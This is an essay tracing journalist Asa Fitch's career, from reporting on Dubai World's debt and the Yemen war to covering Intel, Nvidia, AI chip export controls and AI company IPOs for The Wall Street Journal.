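# Asa Fitch: from Middle East correspondent to semiconductor reporter

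## Reporting from the Middle East

Asa Fitch is an American business journalist who worked as a correspondent in the Middle East for about ten years and then covered the semiconductor industry for The Wall Street Journal. His name appears in The National, an Abu Dhabi newspaper, in early 2010. By November 2018 he was writing about the war in Yemen for the Journal. The Journal announced his move to San Francisco on December 6, 2018, and eliminated his job on March 4, 2025. He shares his name with a nineteenth-century American entomologist.

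Before California, Fitch "spent a decade as a foreign correspondent in the Middle East", wrote Roush (2025) in *Here are the WSJ tech journalists whose jobs were eliminated*, on Talking Biz News, a website about business journalism. Roush names no employer for the decade, and Fitch spent at least some of it at The National, an Abu Dhabi newspaper, so not all ten years were at the Journal. Counting back ten years from December 2018 gives the end of 2008, which fits his credit in The National a little over a year later. He changed papers at some point in the more than eight years between that credit and the Yemen article, and may have worked for someone else in between. Neither Roush's list nor the Journal's 2018 announcement gives the year he joined the Journal.

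### The Dubai World debt

The National's *Dubai World changes tack on debt* ends with an early credit for Fitch, "additional reporting by Asa Fitch". Newspapers use this line to acknowledge someone who made calls or supplied facts for a story that others wrote. It does not show which facts were his, but it does show that he was reporting for the paper on the biggest business story in the Gulf at the time. The article probably dates from early 2010, because it mentions a decree "in December" and an upcoming April 30 deadline, but not the restructuring proposal that Dubai published at the end of March 2010.

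Dubai World is a holding company owned by the government of Dubai. Its businesses included ports, free zones (districts with their own tax and ownership rules) and the property developer Nakheel. On November 25, 2009, the company said it would ask everyone who had lent to it or to Nakheel to "stand still" and extend their loans until at least May 30, 2010, according to MEED's *Dubai World to ask for more time to pay debts*. Under a standstill, lenders agree not to declare a default if the borrower misses a payment during negotiations, since a single missed payment could otherwise wreck the talks.

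The National had learned that Dubai World no longer insisted on this protection. "A standstill is nice to have, but it's not essential," a source close to the company told the paper. Dubai World reasoned that a default during the talks looked unlikely, because the lenders were already cooperating, with meetings or conference calls at least once a week, and government money was covering the interest. The company could therefore try to settle the whole debt before April 30 and skip the intermediate agreement.

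Skipping the standstill would also avoid a dispute that was holding it up. The Dubai Financial Support Fund, which was putting the government's money into Dubai World, wanted its loans repaid before the banks' loans if things went wrong, and the banks objected. If all else failed, Dubai World could take its plan to a special tribunal that Dubai's ruler had created in December, which would give the company ten months, possibly longer, to negotiate.

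Dubai World had at least 12 subsidiaries and controlled at least 78 other units. Its liabilities were roughly $56 billion, including an estimated $33 billion of debt. It kept its port operations and free zones out of the talks, which left $22 billion to negotiate. Accountants had so far found more than 1,000 entities that the restructuring affected. British banks had lent an estimated $5 billion, and four of them (HSBC, Lloyds, Royal Bank of Scotland and Standard Chartered) led the creditors' committee. A banker at one creditor said nobody could finish a plan until the accountants had put a meaningful value on the assets.

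Almost all of the article's useful sources are anonymous people close to the company, the banks and the Dubai government. The only person it quotes by name is Lord Mandelson, then Britain's business secretary, on the damage a bad outcome could do to Dubai's reputation. The anonymity makes the claims harder to check, but reporters had to rely on such sources because a state company in the middle of a negotiation had little reason to explain itself in public.

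The company's optimism was only partly justified. Dubai released a proposal before the April deadline. Creditors outside the government would get back all of their $14.2 billion, but as new debt due after five and eight years, according to Euromoney's *Non-government creditors to Dubai World will be repaid in full*. The Dubai government would put in $9.5 billion of new money. Getting every signature took much longer. The process lasted 19 months, and the final deal covered $24.9 billion, according to The National's *Reaping rewards from Dubai World debt deal*.

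Of the $9.5 billion, $5.7 billion was left over from loans that Abu Dhabi had made to Dubai the year before. This put The National in a delicate position, because it was covering a rescue that its home emirate was helping to finance. The World Economic Forum's profile *The National* describes the paper as a leading English-language daily in the region, published by the Abu Dhabi Media Company. William Spindle, its business editor from 2007 to 2011, had come from the Journal, where he was assistant foreign editor, according to the World Economic Forum's *William K Spindle*. Fitch later moved to the Journal too, but there is no evidence that this connection led him there.

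### What the beat covers

A beat is the subject or set of companies that a reporter is assigned to cover. In the Gulf, a business beat involves a surprising amount of government reporting, because the state owns many of the largest companies, often has a stake in the banks that lend to them, and depends on the oil revenue that supports both. The accounts below are by people other than Fitch and show what a business correspondent there had to know.

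The first subject is state companies, and Dubai World remained the best example for years. When it later renegotiated its debts, the deal affected other businesses in the emirate. The National's *Dubai World's debt deal marks start of a new era for emirate* reported that Emirates NBD, Dubai World's biggest single lender, could move $2.3 billion of loans out of the "non-performing" category. DP World, the ports company, had bought a free-zone business from Dubai World, its 80 percent owner. The sale freed about $3.5 billion, which let Dubai World repay early some of its debt due in 2015. A reporter who covered the purchase only as ports news would have missed much of its significance.

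Sovereign wealth funds, which invest a government's surplus money, are harder to understand than ordinary investors because profit may be only one of their aims. Mubadala, in Abu Dhabi, disliked the label. O'Neill wrote in *Mubadala sets a model for Middle East wealth funds* that the government owned all of it, but that it focused on developing the emirate's economy, and that a foreign company seeking its money should also bring some business to Abu Dhabi. The return on a Mubadala investment might therefore be a factory or a training program in the emirate, and a correspondent who looked only at the price would misjudge the deal.

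The airlines raise a similar problem for reporters on this beat, who often have to ask how much of a company's growth came from good management and how much from its state owner. Emirates, Etihad and Qatar Airways built their business on connecting distant cities with one stop in the Gulf. Dubai International passed London's Heathrow in 2014 as the world's busiest airport for international passengers, according to figures announced in January 2015. It handled almost 70 million of them, about 6 percent more than the year before, while Heathrow was nearly full. The Baker Institute's *Gulf Airlines and the Changing Map of Global Aviation* attributes part of the three carriers' success to a "state capitalist" model of development and to the absence of the political and legal constraints that older American and European airlines faced.

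When oil prices fall, a government's finances depend on how long its savings last, and outsiders may not know how large those savings are. The rating agency S&P warned that pressure to downgrade Abu Dhabi would grow if its reserves fell below 100 percent of GDP, although it thought this unlikely within two years. But estimates of the assets of the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority, the emirate's main fund, varied so much that the exact ratio was unknown, according to The National's *S&P says transparency would be key to new credit rating for Abu Dhabi*. Bahrain and Oman were in more danger, as S&P considered low oil prices a significant threat to their ratings.

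### Iran and Yemen

By 2018 Fitch was in the Journal's Middle East bureau, and the work his editors singled out was no longer about corporate debt. The bureau still covered business and economics, and its deputy chief, Michael Amon, led that coverage in 2018 and 2019, according to a later staff memo published by Talking Biz News. But when the Journal's business editor, Jamie Heller, announced Fitch's transfer to San Francisco, she wrote that he had "helped lead the way on our coverage of Iran and Yemen" (Roush, 2018, *WSJ shuffles media reporters, has openings*).

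This praise comes from a welcome note, so it should be discounted a little. Nearly everyone in the memo gets a compliment, and "helped" means that Fitch shared the job with others. Heller mentions none of his articles. Still, she chose to introduce a new technology reporter through his work on two countries in crisis, when she could have focused on companies and markets.

Iran's crisis that year was largely economic. The United States had withdrawn from the 2015 nuclear agreement in May, and in June the rial fell to a new low. WNYC's *In Tehran, Economic Protests Flare As Iran's Currency Plunges* (2018) describes how protesters in Tehran called on shopkeepers to close, shut down much of the Grand Bazaar and marched to the gates of parliament, where police tried to disperse them with what appeared to be tear gas. A reporter who had covered banks and state finances in the Gulf would have had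 some preparation for such a story. Fitch's own reporting on Iran is much harder to document than his work on Yemen.

In *Intensified Yemen Attacks Complicate U.S. Peace Plans*, Fitch and Fassihi (2018) wrote about Hodeidah, a Red Sea port through which much of Yemen's food arrived. The Houthis, an Iranian-backed Yemeni militia, held the city. A Saudi-led coalition was bombing the area around it while its Yemeni allies advanced on the ground. Aid workers there had counted more than 200 airstrikes since November 3. The military-affairs site Small Wars Journal reposted the opening of the article on November 10, so the rate was nearly 30 strikes a day or more.

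The timing of the airstrikes was important to the argument. In October Saudi agents had killed Jamal Khashoggi, a Saudi journalist, and the uproar seemed to give Washington an opening to press for a cease-fire. Mike Pompeo, the U.S. secretary of state, called for one by the end of November. Ten days later the fighting was heavier and peace talks had faltered. Fitch and Fassihi argued that the prospect of talks gave the coalition a reason to attack, because it wanted to improve its position before negotiating. If they were right, the American call for a cease-fire may have made the fighting around Hodeidah worse in the short run.

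The count of airstrikes is best read as an estimate, because it came from people on the spot who had a good but limited view of the bombing. The account of the coalition's motive is a plausible interpretation. The two reporters were careful about the consequences, calling the offensive a "potential obstacle" to the American effort, which is about what it proved to be. Within weeks, a Houthi leader said the group would send delegates to talks in Sweden if their return was guaranteed, according to a news summary from the Council on Foreign Relations. The summary also reported renewed fighting in Hodeidah and a 63–37 vote in the U.S. Senate to advance a measure against American military support for the coalition.

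The talks in Sweden produced the Stockholm Agreement, under which both sides were to pull forces back from Hodeidah. In January 2019 the UN Security Council authorized a six-month mission to support it. The Congressional Research Service (2018) reported in a March 2019 update of its Yemen study that the agreement was still unfulfilled, although UN officials spoke of "significant progress" toward a first phase of withdrawals. The coalition was still demanding that the Houthis disarm, give up their ballistic missiles and hand back the capital, Sanaa.

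## Covering chips and artificial intelligence from San Francisco

Fitch had a broad beat in San Francisco. He would cover "advanced technologies, including the chipmakers and artificial intelligence broadly", according to the memo announcing his move, which Roush published on December 6, 2018. Others in the memo had narrower beats, such as pay television, and the San Francisco bureau was advertising for someone to cover only Facebook.

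It made sense to cover chips and AI together. Eleven months earlier, The New York Times' *Big Bets on A.I. Open a New Frontier for Chip Start-Ups, Too* (2018) had described an industry with settled leaders. Intel's chips ran more than 80 percent of the world's personal computers, while Qualcomm and Nvidia were strong in smartphones and gaming devices. AI threatened their position because it worked better with new kinds of chips. The Times saw an opening for start-ups, but the biggest winner was Nvidia, whose graphics processors were well suited to AI.

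An online list of Fitch's articles includes Journal reports on Intel's reorganization, China's older-generation chips, Microsoft's rivalry with OpenAI and problems with Nvidia's Blackwell chip. He may have written any of these four with others, because such lists can leave out co-authors and outlets that repeated the Journal's reports usually credited only the newspaper.

### Intel's factories

A chip designer plans the circuits and their layout. A factory then prints the pattern onto a disc of silicon, one layer at a time. Nvidia and Qualcomm design their chips but pay a foundry, a company that makes chips to other firms' designs, to manufacture them. The largest foundry is Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). Intel both designed and manufactured its own chips. This was a great advantage while its factories were the best in the world, but when they fell behind TSMC's, Intel's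 products suffered and it still had to pay for the factories.

Pat Gelsinger, who became Intel's chief executive in 2021, wanted to keep Intel's factories and open them to outside customers. He set out the next step in a letter to employees on October 11, 2022, reproduced in TechPowerUp's *Intel Embraces an Internal Foundry Model* (2022). The Journal reported that the factories would take orders from Intel's own engineers and from other chip companies "on an equal footing", according to ETCentric's *Intel to Restructure Chip Design and Manufacturing Divisions* (2022).

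Much of the change concerned who bears the cost of a decision. Gelsinger gave the example of a "stepping", a revised version of a chip that engineers order to fix errors or improve the chip, and that takes up factory time. Under the new system, a team that wanted another stepping would have to consider the effect on its own profit margin, and the factory would judge the request by its actual cost. Intel would also keep separate accounts for manufacturing so it could compare its factories with the best foundries.

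Intel had good reason to look for waste. Worldwide third-quarter PC shipments had just fallen 19.5 percent year over year, from 84.5 million to 68 million, and Bloomberg was reporting that Intel might cut thousands of its roughly 113,700 jobs.

The report's main finding is solid because it rested on a letter from the chief executive. It was less certain that the plan would work. Separate accounts can show how much a factory loses, but they don't make it competitive, and some potential customers would have to give their designs to a rival. Gelsinger tried to address that concern in February 2024 by dividing Intel into a product business and a foundry business. He promised outside customers strict confidentiality, according to Fortune (2024), which also noted that Intel's habit of putting its own products first had largely held the foundry back.

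That April, Intel disclosed in its new accounts that its foundry business had an operating loss of about $7 billion in 2023. In September, Gelsinger announced plans to make the foundry an independent subsidiary that could raise money from outside investors, as CRN's *6 Big Intel Changes, Wins Outlined By CEO* reported.

### Export controls and China's older chips

Export controls are government rules that restrict the sale of listed goods or technology to particular countries or buyers. In October 2022 the United States introduced sweeping controls that, according to Malay Mail (2023), cut off China's access to top AI chips from Nvidia, AMD and Intel. An AI chip is a processor built to train or run AI models, usually in a data center. Nvidia responded with the A800, a version of its A100 chip that exchanged data with other chips more slowly to stay within the limits.

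In June 2023 Fitch, Yuka Hayashi and John D. McKinnon reported in the Journal, citing unnamed people familiar with the plans, that the Commerce Department was considering new limits that would cover such chips too. A month later, two members of Congress, Mike Gallagher and Raja Krishnamoorthi, urged the department to tighten the controls because Chinese companies had found ways around them, according to the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (*Gallagher, Krishnamoorthi*, 2023). Chip companies were lobbying to keep the rules unchanged. That October the government extended the controls to the A800, as the reporters' sources had suggested it might. In late 2026 the United States still restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, though the limits have changed several times. IANS (2026) reported in February that lawmakers were pressing for tighter curbs.

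Gallagher, a Republican, and Krishnamoorthi, a Democrat, led the House committee on China. On January 5, 2024, they wrote to the administration again, this time about older-generation chips, which cars, appliances and weapons use in large numbers. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 defines these chips as 28 nanometers or older, according to ThePrint. The nanometer figure is now mostly a label for a chip's generation, with larger numbers for older generations.

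In the letter, published by the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2024), the lawmakers argued that Chinese subsidies would produce more of these chips than China needed, and that the surplus would flood world markets and undermine efforts to make the chips elsewhere. The United States might then depend on China for parts that its army and carmakers cannot do without, and China could refuse to sell them. The lawmakers compared this with Russia's search for chips to keep making weapons under Western sanctions.

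China planned 22 new or much enlarged factories using 300-millimeter silicon wafers between 2022 and 2026, compared with 10 in North America. A new state-backed fund aimed to raise $41 billion, on top of the tens of billions from an earlier fund. China also accounted for nearly half of recent sales at Lam Research and ASML, two of the main suppliers of chipmaking equipment.

Their figures on market share are less convincing. They cited an estimate that China and Taiwan could together account for 80 percent of the world's production of chips between 20 and 45 nanometers. But Taiwan's factories are not under Beijing's control, and many American companies depend on them, so the combined figure is a poor measure of China's power over the market. The estimate for chips between 50 and 180 nanometers is more relevant, since it puts China's share alone at around half of the world's foundry capacity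 within a decade.

The Journal reported on the letter, and the Washington Examiner's *Lawmakers call on administration to address China's dominance of older chips* (2024) repeated its account, saying that the lawmakers wanted to keep China from getting the tools to make older chips. In the letter, they instead asked whether the government had the power to impose "component tariffs", which are duties on the chip itself, and what new powers it would need if not. The lawmakers may have told the Journal more than they wrote, or the Examiner may have misreported the story. Many Chinese chips reach the United States inside other products. A component tariff could cover a chip inside an imported washing machine, which an ordinary chip tariff would miss, but customs officers would have to know which chips each machine contained.

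They asked for a briefing within 60 days and said it was "time for action", but the government took longer to act. In December 2024, with weeks left in office, the Biden administration was preparing to investigate China's older chips, Lim (2024) reported in *The U.S. reportedly plans to investigate China's dominance of legacy chips*. It opened the investigation that month. A year later the Trump administration concluded that China's practices were unreasonable but put off any tariff increase until June 2027.

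### Sam Altman's trillions

Fitch's most widely repeated story is probably one he wrote with Keach Hagey, whose beat in the 2018 memo was the overlap between media and technology. On February 8, 2024, they reported that Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, was seeking trillions of dollars to expand the world's capacity to make chips and run AI. According to Daily Sabah's summary, Altman had suggested building dozens of chip factories within a few years with money from Middle Eastern investors. He had met Masayoshi Son, the head of the Japanese investment company SoftBank, as well as senior officials from the United Arab Emirates and representatives of TSMC.

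Three weeks earlier, in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman is fundraising for a network of AI chips*, Ludlow, Bass and colleagues (2024) had already reported for Bloomberg that Altman was trying to raise billions for chip factories because he expected a lasting shortage. Hagey and Fitch added the scale of the plan. Their upper figure, $7 trillion, was 13 times the value of all the chips sold in the world in 2023 and more than the entire US federal budget, according to Fortune (2024). Sam Lessin, a Silicon Valley investor, dismissed the plan as "showmanship". Sasha Luccioni, a climate researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, warned about the natural resources such spending would use up.

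The sources for the $7 trillion figure were unnamed. OpenAI confirmed to the Journal only that it had held "productive discussions" about chips, energy and data centers, and gave no sum. The Information soon published a rebuttal, *No, Sam Altman Isn't Raising Trillions of Dollars For Chips*. The two accounts can be reconciled if $7 trillion was the cost of everything Altman wanted to see built, which is more believable than a target for one fundraising round. Many companies, spending for years on power stations and data centers as well as chip factories, could reach trillions without Altman raising anything close to that himself.

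Nothing on that scale followed at first. In January 2025 OpenAI, SoftBank, the software company Oracle and the Abu Dhabi investment firm MGX announced Stargate, a venture that plans to spend up to $500 billion on AI infrastructure in the United States by 2029. That is a fourteenth of $7 trillion, and the money is mainly for data centers. Still, SoftBank and an Emirati investor both joined, so Hagey and Fitch had identified some of the right people. Altman also kept talking about trillions. Sunday Times (2025) reported in October that he had given few details of how he would pay for his biggest ideas, and that critics thought OpenAI's seemingly circular deals with companies such as Nvidia made growth look greater than it was.

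The story's joint byline does not show which reporter contributed the Emirati part, though Fitch had covered business in Abu Dhabi.

### Microsoft and OpenAI

The August 2024 story about OpenAI needed no anonymous sources because Microsoft had named OpenAI as a competitor in its annual report, adding it to the lists for AI products and for search and news advertising. The two companies were selling similar AI services to the same customers, and OpenAI had just announced a test of its own search engine. The listing still looked odd because Microsoft had reportedly invested about $13 billion in OpenAI and supplied the computing power for its models.

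A regulatory filing is good evidence that Microsoft saw some competition but weak evidence of a quarrel, because companies tend to name many rivals in these documents in case investors later complain about an omitted risk. The partnership loosened afterward. When OpenAI announced Stargate with Oracle, a rival of Microsoft in cloud computing, Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's computing power but kept a right of first refusal on new capacity.

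### Why Blackwell was late

Nvidia announced its Blackwell line of AI chips in March 2024. On August 2, The Information reported a delay that could last three months or more, and the research firm SemiAnalysis backed this up two days later, according to CRN's *Nvidia Delays Next-Gen Blackwell GPUs Due To Design Issues*. On August 6, Wu and King (2024) drew on Bloomberg's own sources to report in *Nvidia chip delays risk eroding its AI edge* that Nvidia had hit engineering snags in two new chips. The Journal's article later that month came after these reports and explained the cause, tracing the problems to the difficulty of combining two processors and several memory parts in one product.

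Chipmaking machines can print only a limited area at a time, and Nvidia's processors had already reached that limit. To build a larger one, Nvidia had to join processors together. Blackwell has two full-size processors with 104 billion transistors each, according to The Next Platform, and software treats the pair as one. The memory sits beside them in the same package, close enough to supply data at very high speed.

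Each part added to a chip package makes a failure more likely. Suppose a package holds two processors and eight stacks of memory, and each part, with its connections, has a 99 percent chance of working. If failures are independent, all ten parts work in about 90 percent of packages (0.99 to the tenth power). If each part has a 95 percent chance of working, that share drops to about 60 percent. One bad part can also waste the nine good ones, because the maker cannot easily take a finished package apart. Heat can also bend the package and break connections, because the materials expand at different rates.

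Nvidia said in late August that it had changed the mask, the template for printing the processor, to raise the share of working chips, which suggests that assembly was only part of the problem. Jensen Huang, its chief executive, later said the flaw was completely fixed, and the company expected to ship Blackwell by the end of the year, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA CEO Says Blackwell GPU Design Flaw Affecting Yields Is 100% Fixed*. The chips' complexity still caused trouble for large customers, who took much longer to use them at scale, according to The Information's *How Nvidia and Big Customers Finally Conquered Blackwell 'Challenges'*.

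### Fitch's judgment of Intel

On December 2, 2024, Intel announced that Gelsinger had left the day before. Officially he retired, though The Wall Street Journal called it an ouster. Fitch discussed what had gone wrong in *The Chip Business Is Booming. Why Isn't Intel?*, an episode of the newspaper's podcast, The Journal. He thought that if anyone could have turned the company around, it was Gelsinger.

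Fitch's view was reasonable. Gelsinger had spent about 30 years at Intel earlier in his career and had been its first chief technology officer, so he knew the factories as few outsiders could. The view is also compatible with a harsh verdict on the results, because the best available person can still fail if the job is too hard. According to the headline of a Journal article recommended on the episode's page, Gelsinger destroyed $150 billion of value.

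Four former Intel directors thought the company's structure was the problem. Brice (2024) reports in *A month before Intel CEO's surprise exit, former board members warned* that they argued publicly in October 2024 that Intel was running out of time and should split in two. If they were right, it mattered less who ran the combined company.

Lip-Bu Tan took over Intel in March 2025 and began by scaling back Gelsinger's expansion. The company planned to cut more than 20 percent of its staff and had delayed much of its planned factory construction, including a huge site in Ohio. Fortune reported that analysts did not expect sales to return to their old level for years, if ever. Intel got outside help that summer and fall, when the US government took a stake of about 10 percent and Nvidia agreed to invest $5 billion.

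By 2026 Intel was in better shape, and some of the credit belongs to Gelsinger. In his 2022 letter he had promised five new generations of manufacturing technology in four years. The last of them, 18A, is now in Intel's Panther Lake processor, according to *SMIC narrows Intel's metal pitch gap* (Li and Yang, 2026). Tan inherited that work when it was nearly finished. He also had government and Nvidia money that Gelsinger didn't, and he was more willing to cut. Fitch's remark holds up fairly well as a judgment of who could repair Intel's technology, but it looks too pessimistic about who could rescue the company, because a different chief executive did make progress with the same factories.

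The recovery is incomplete, particularly in the foundry business. Chip companies want an alternative to TSMC for packaging, the step that caused Nvidia so much trouble with Blackwell, because TSMC's capacity remains tight. Intel's alternative, EMIB-T, will not reach real mass production until 2027, according to Unimicron, a Taiwanese company that makes the boards on which such packages sit. Wang (2026) reported in July, in *Unimicron says Intel's EMIB-T will not reach mass production until 2027*, that three suppliers of those boards are aiming for an initial yield of only 50 percent.

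## The 2025 job cut and public commentary since

On March 4, 2025, The Wall Street Journal cut the jobs of six technology reporters, including Fitch, and five editors. Roush published the names of all eleven the next day, but he did not name two other reporters who were offered buyouts.

The job cut included Fitch, who covered Intel, Nvidia and Qualcomm; Tom Gryta, who edited semiconductor stories; and Jason Dean, the global technology editor, who had been at the paper for 24 years. Ben Fritz, the artificial intelligence editor, and the reporters assigned to Apple, Google and Microsoft also lost their jobs.

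Roush gives no reason for the cuts and doesn't name anyone who took over coverage of the chip companies. The cuts look more like a reorganization than a judgment of anyone's work, because a business newspaper can hardly stop covering Apple, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia.

### Writing for the Journal again

Fitch was writing for the Journal again by May 11, 2026, when it published his article *AI's Next Phase Plays Into TSMC's Hands*, according to Chip Briefing's *Weekly* (2026), a newsletter that carried a long excerpt. It is unclear what he did in the fourteen months before that, or whether he returned as an employee or a freelancer. A podcast index lists two recordings with him from June 2026 but names no employer.

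The article may have come from Heard on the Street, the Journal's investment commentary column. Chip Briefing credits only the newspaper, but Fitch wrote that TSMC's stock "doesn't look expensive", a judgment news reporters don't normally make.

Fitch began with demand, noting that Microsoft, Meta, Alphabet and Amazon planned $725 billion of capital spending in 2026, much of it on AI chips. Investors had lately preferred the makers of memory chips, whose prices had soared, as well as Intel and AMD, because autonomous AI agents need more central processors. Fitch suggested that TSMC was in the best position, since it makes Nvidia's AI chips and nearly every other important kind of chip except memory.

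TSMC's gross margin, the share of sales left after the cost of making the chips, had risen from about 59 percent to about 66 percent in a year. Fitch attributed this to busier factories. A chipmaker with $100 of sales, $30 of fixed factory costs and $11 of costs that rise with output would have a margin of 59 percent. If its sales grew by 30 percent at the same prices, the fixed costs would stay at $30 and the others would rise to about $14, so the margin would reach 66 percent.

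The same arithmetic works in reverse when orders fall, so Fitch's conclusion that TSMC offered a lot of reward for "relatively little risk" is the weakest part of the article. He acknowledged that the industry has cycles. In Samsung's last one, it built too much capacity for flash memory and its operating profit then fell by half in 2019, according to an Economist article excerpted in the same issue of Chip Briefing. TSMC is safer than a memory maker because its customers cannot easily move their designs to another factory, but it would still suffer if AI spending dropped.

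### The queue to go public

In the June recordings, Fitch discussed AI companies that were preparing an initial public offering (IPO), their first sale of shares to the public. He argued that the first to list would affect how investors received the rest. This is plausible because investors had no market price for a large AI developer, and the first listing would give them one for comparison. If its shares did badly, the next company might have to accept a lower price or wait.

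Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had filed confidentially for an IPO by June 1. Its latest funding round had valued it at $900 billion before the new investment, and the filing put pressure on OpenAI to hurry, according to The Information's *Anthropic Confidentially Files for IPO, Nvidia's New Chip for PCs* (2026). By June 9 OpenAI was also in line to go public, Semafor reported. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company, went public before either of them, debuting on the Nasdaq that week in what The Information's *Inside SpaceX's Historic $2T IPO* (2026) called a $2 trillion IPO.

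Whether SpaceX was the first AI company to list depends on how "AI company" is defined. Cerebras, which makes AI chips, was about to go public in mid-May. Rike and Buchanan (2026) judged in *AI to ROI News & Analysis* that SpaceX was "turning into" an AI company only by October, and people who bought its shares in June were also investing in its rocket and satellite internet businesses.

If SpaceX does count, its reception fits Fitch's argument. Its bankers had orders for twice as many shares as it planned to sell, its later earnings beat expectations by a wide margin, and Anthropic continued with its plans to go public. But Anthropic had filed before SpaceX's debut and might have gone ahead anyway. A better test is whether investors' response to Anthropic's shares changes the price or timing of OpenAI's offering.

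Fitch also argued that SpaceX's offering, which Semafor expected to raise $75 billion, would absorb much of the available capital. Others shared this concern. The head of Databricks, a $134 billion software company that had long considered an IPO, called it "a terrible year to go public", and Mitchell Green, who runs the investment firm Lead Edge Capital, wondered where the $75 billion would come from.

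The sum was huge for an IPO but less than 4 percent of SpaceX's $2 trillion valuation, so investors had to find far less cash than the valuation suggests. Index funds could have made the drain on other shares worse, because they hold whatever is in a stock index and would have to sell a little of everything else to buy SpaceX if it joined one. According to Evans (2026), in *7 June 2026*, Nasdaq agreed to change its rules for the giant new listings but S&P refused, and S&P's decision mattered more.

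Flapping Airplanes, a new AI lab, raised $1 billion in October, and SpaceX raised another $40 billion that fall from the investment firm Apollo to buy processors for its cloud business. The IPO evidently did not keep the largest AI companies or the most fashionable start-ups from raising money. Fitch's warning may still hold for more ordinary companies, which depend on stock-market investors and cannot raise nearly as much privately.

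### Circular dealings

Fitch thought Anthropic's filing could show how much it depends on customers and investors such as Amazon and Google. Both companies own stakes in Anthropic, rent computing power to it and offer its models to their own cloud customers. Money can therefore circulate between them and Anthropic, and it is hard for outsiders to tell how much of the growth comes from people who simply want the product.

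Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in an AI company, which spends all of it on the chipmaker's products. The chips cost $4 billion to make. The chipmaker reports $10 billion of sales and $6 billion of gross profit, and it owns a stake that it values at $10 billion. But the only money it received was its own $10 billion, so it has in effect bought the stake for the $4 billion it spent making the chips.

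That may be a good investment. If the AI company uses the chips to sell services that people want, it can pay for its next order with its customers' money. If the services don't sell, the stake becomes worthless and the chipmaker writes off $10 billion, turning its earlier $6 billion profit into a $4 billion loss. It also loses a customer that accounted for $10 billion of its sales.

The danger for shareholders is that the chipmaker reports the profit before anyone knows whether the AI company has a lasting business. If they value the chipmaker at 20 times its annual profit and assume the $6 billion will recur every year, they add $120 billion to its market value, ignoring taxes and other costs. Even an unfinished deal can lift valuations. Nvidia's plan to invest $100 billion in OpenAI helped fuel a rally in AI stocks in 2025, but two months later Nvidia's finance chief admitted that the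 companies still had not signed the deal, according to a headline in Fortune's *Chips* section.

An IPO filing is a sensible place to look for such dependence. American rules require a company to disclose how much of its revenue comes from any customer that accounts for 10 percent or more, and to describe many of its dealings with large shareholders. But Anthropic used a procedure that lets a company show regulators a draft before making it public. As Evans pointed out, investors in June could read SpaceX's figures but not Anthropic's.

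Anthropic's draft leaked in October. Rike and Buchanan's account of it mentions huge revenue, possibly slowing growth and huge commitments to buy computing power. A week later they reported that Anthropic had released the draft and was aiming to list in mid-November.

The commitments support part of Fitch's concern, because large computing bills are hard to cut if growth slows, but they do not show how much of the revenue is circular. A hospital that buys Claude through Amazon's cloud is paying with its own money, even though Amazon handles the sale. It would be more worrying if an investor bought Claude for its own use mainly to support the value of its stake.

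Broadcom, which helps other companies design and produce custom AI chips, made the clearest circular deal of the fall. It arranged and backed a $63 billion financing package, almost as large as SpaceX's IPO, so that Anthropic could buy chips from Broadcom. Borrowing also carries a risk that the example above leaves out, since lenders expect repayment on schedule whether or not the borrower is doing well. If Anthropic could not pay, Broadcom might have to cover some of the cost of chips it had already counted as sales.

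Such a failure would also affect TSMC, which depends on orders from chip designers. If they lost customers whose purchases they had financed, TSMC's expensive factories would make fewer chips. Fitch's two subjects that spring were closely related, because the risk in TSMC's stock depends partly on how much of the demand for AI chips comes from outside the circle of financing.

### Qualcomm and Nvidia's market

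Fitch was also cautious about a chipmaker trying to enter Nvidia's data-center market. The company was apparently Qualcomm, part of his old beat at the Journal. He referred to its April earnings. Signal Hub's *Semiconductors & Advanced Manufacturing* (2026) described reports in May that Qualcomm was developing custom chips for an unnamed large cloud company, with the first shipments due in December.

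Qualcomm told investors on June 24 that it expected annual sales of more than $15 billion from AI components for data centers by fiscal 2029, according to Wahba (2026) in *Qualcomm's big AI gamble*. Its shares rose as much as 15 percent that day but lost most of the gain by Friday, when investors were selling many large technology stocks. Those sales would be a big new business for Qualcomm, but they equal only about 2 percent of the $725 billion that the four big technology companies planned to spend in 2026.

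Nvidia's software is a large part of the difficulty. Many developers write AI programs with CUDA, a platform for Nvidia's own processors. A customer who switches to another chip may have to adapt and retest those programs, so a cheaper chip can cost more overall. Qualcomm announced a $3.9 billion acquisition of Modular, an AI software company, to get a platform that could compete with CUDA.

Its technical case is mostly about memory. An AI model produces an answer piece by piece, and the chip has to read much of the model from memory for each piece, so slow memory slows the answer. Qualcomm (2026) plans to stack processors and memory to shorten the path between them. It has designed its AI250 card to read 133 terabytes a second, 18 times as much as the earlier AI200. At that rate, the card could read a 100-gigabyte model about 1,330 times a second, compared with about 74 for the AI200.

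These figures are targets. Qualcomm does not expect to send customers samples of the AI250's new memory technology until mid-2027, or samples of its next card, the AI300, until 2028. It compares its cards with existing chips, and Nvidia will have newer ones by then.

Qualcomm also announced an agreement with Meta that day. It covers central processors, the general-purpose chips that run a server. Intel and AMD are the established suppliers of those chips, so the agreement threatens Nvidia less than it might seem to. Qualcomm expects to sell its processor from 2028, aiming to meet the same demand from AI agents that Fitch had described in May.

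In September Qualcomm announced a collaboration with Amazon on several generations of products for AI data centers. Signing up Meta and Amazon within three months is real progress, but Fitch's caution still looks justified because neither company has to give up Nvidia's chips to buy Qualcomm's.
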